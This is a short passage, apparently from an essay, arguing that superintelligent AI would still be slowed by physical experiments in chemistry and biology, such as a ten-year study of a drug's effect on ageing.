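ASI also has to outperform large groups of experts in nearly every field, including those where experiments don't run on computers. Faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions, and nobody can yet simulate a new organism accurately enough to skip growing it. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments a biologist needs, and more money can pay for many at once, but a study of how a drug affects ageing over ten years still takes ten years unless somebody finds a reliable early sign of the result.
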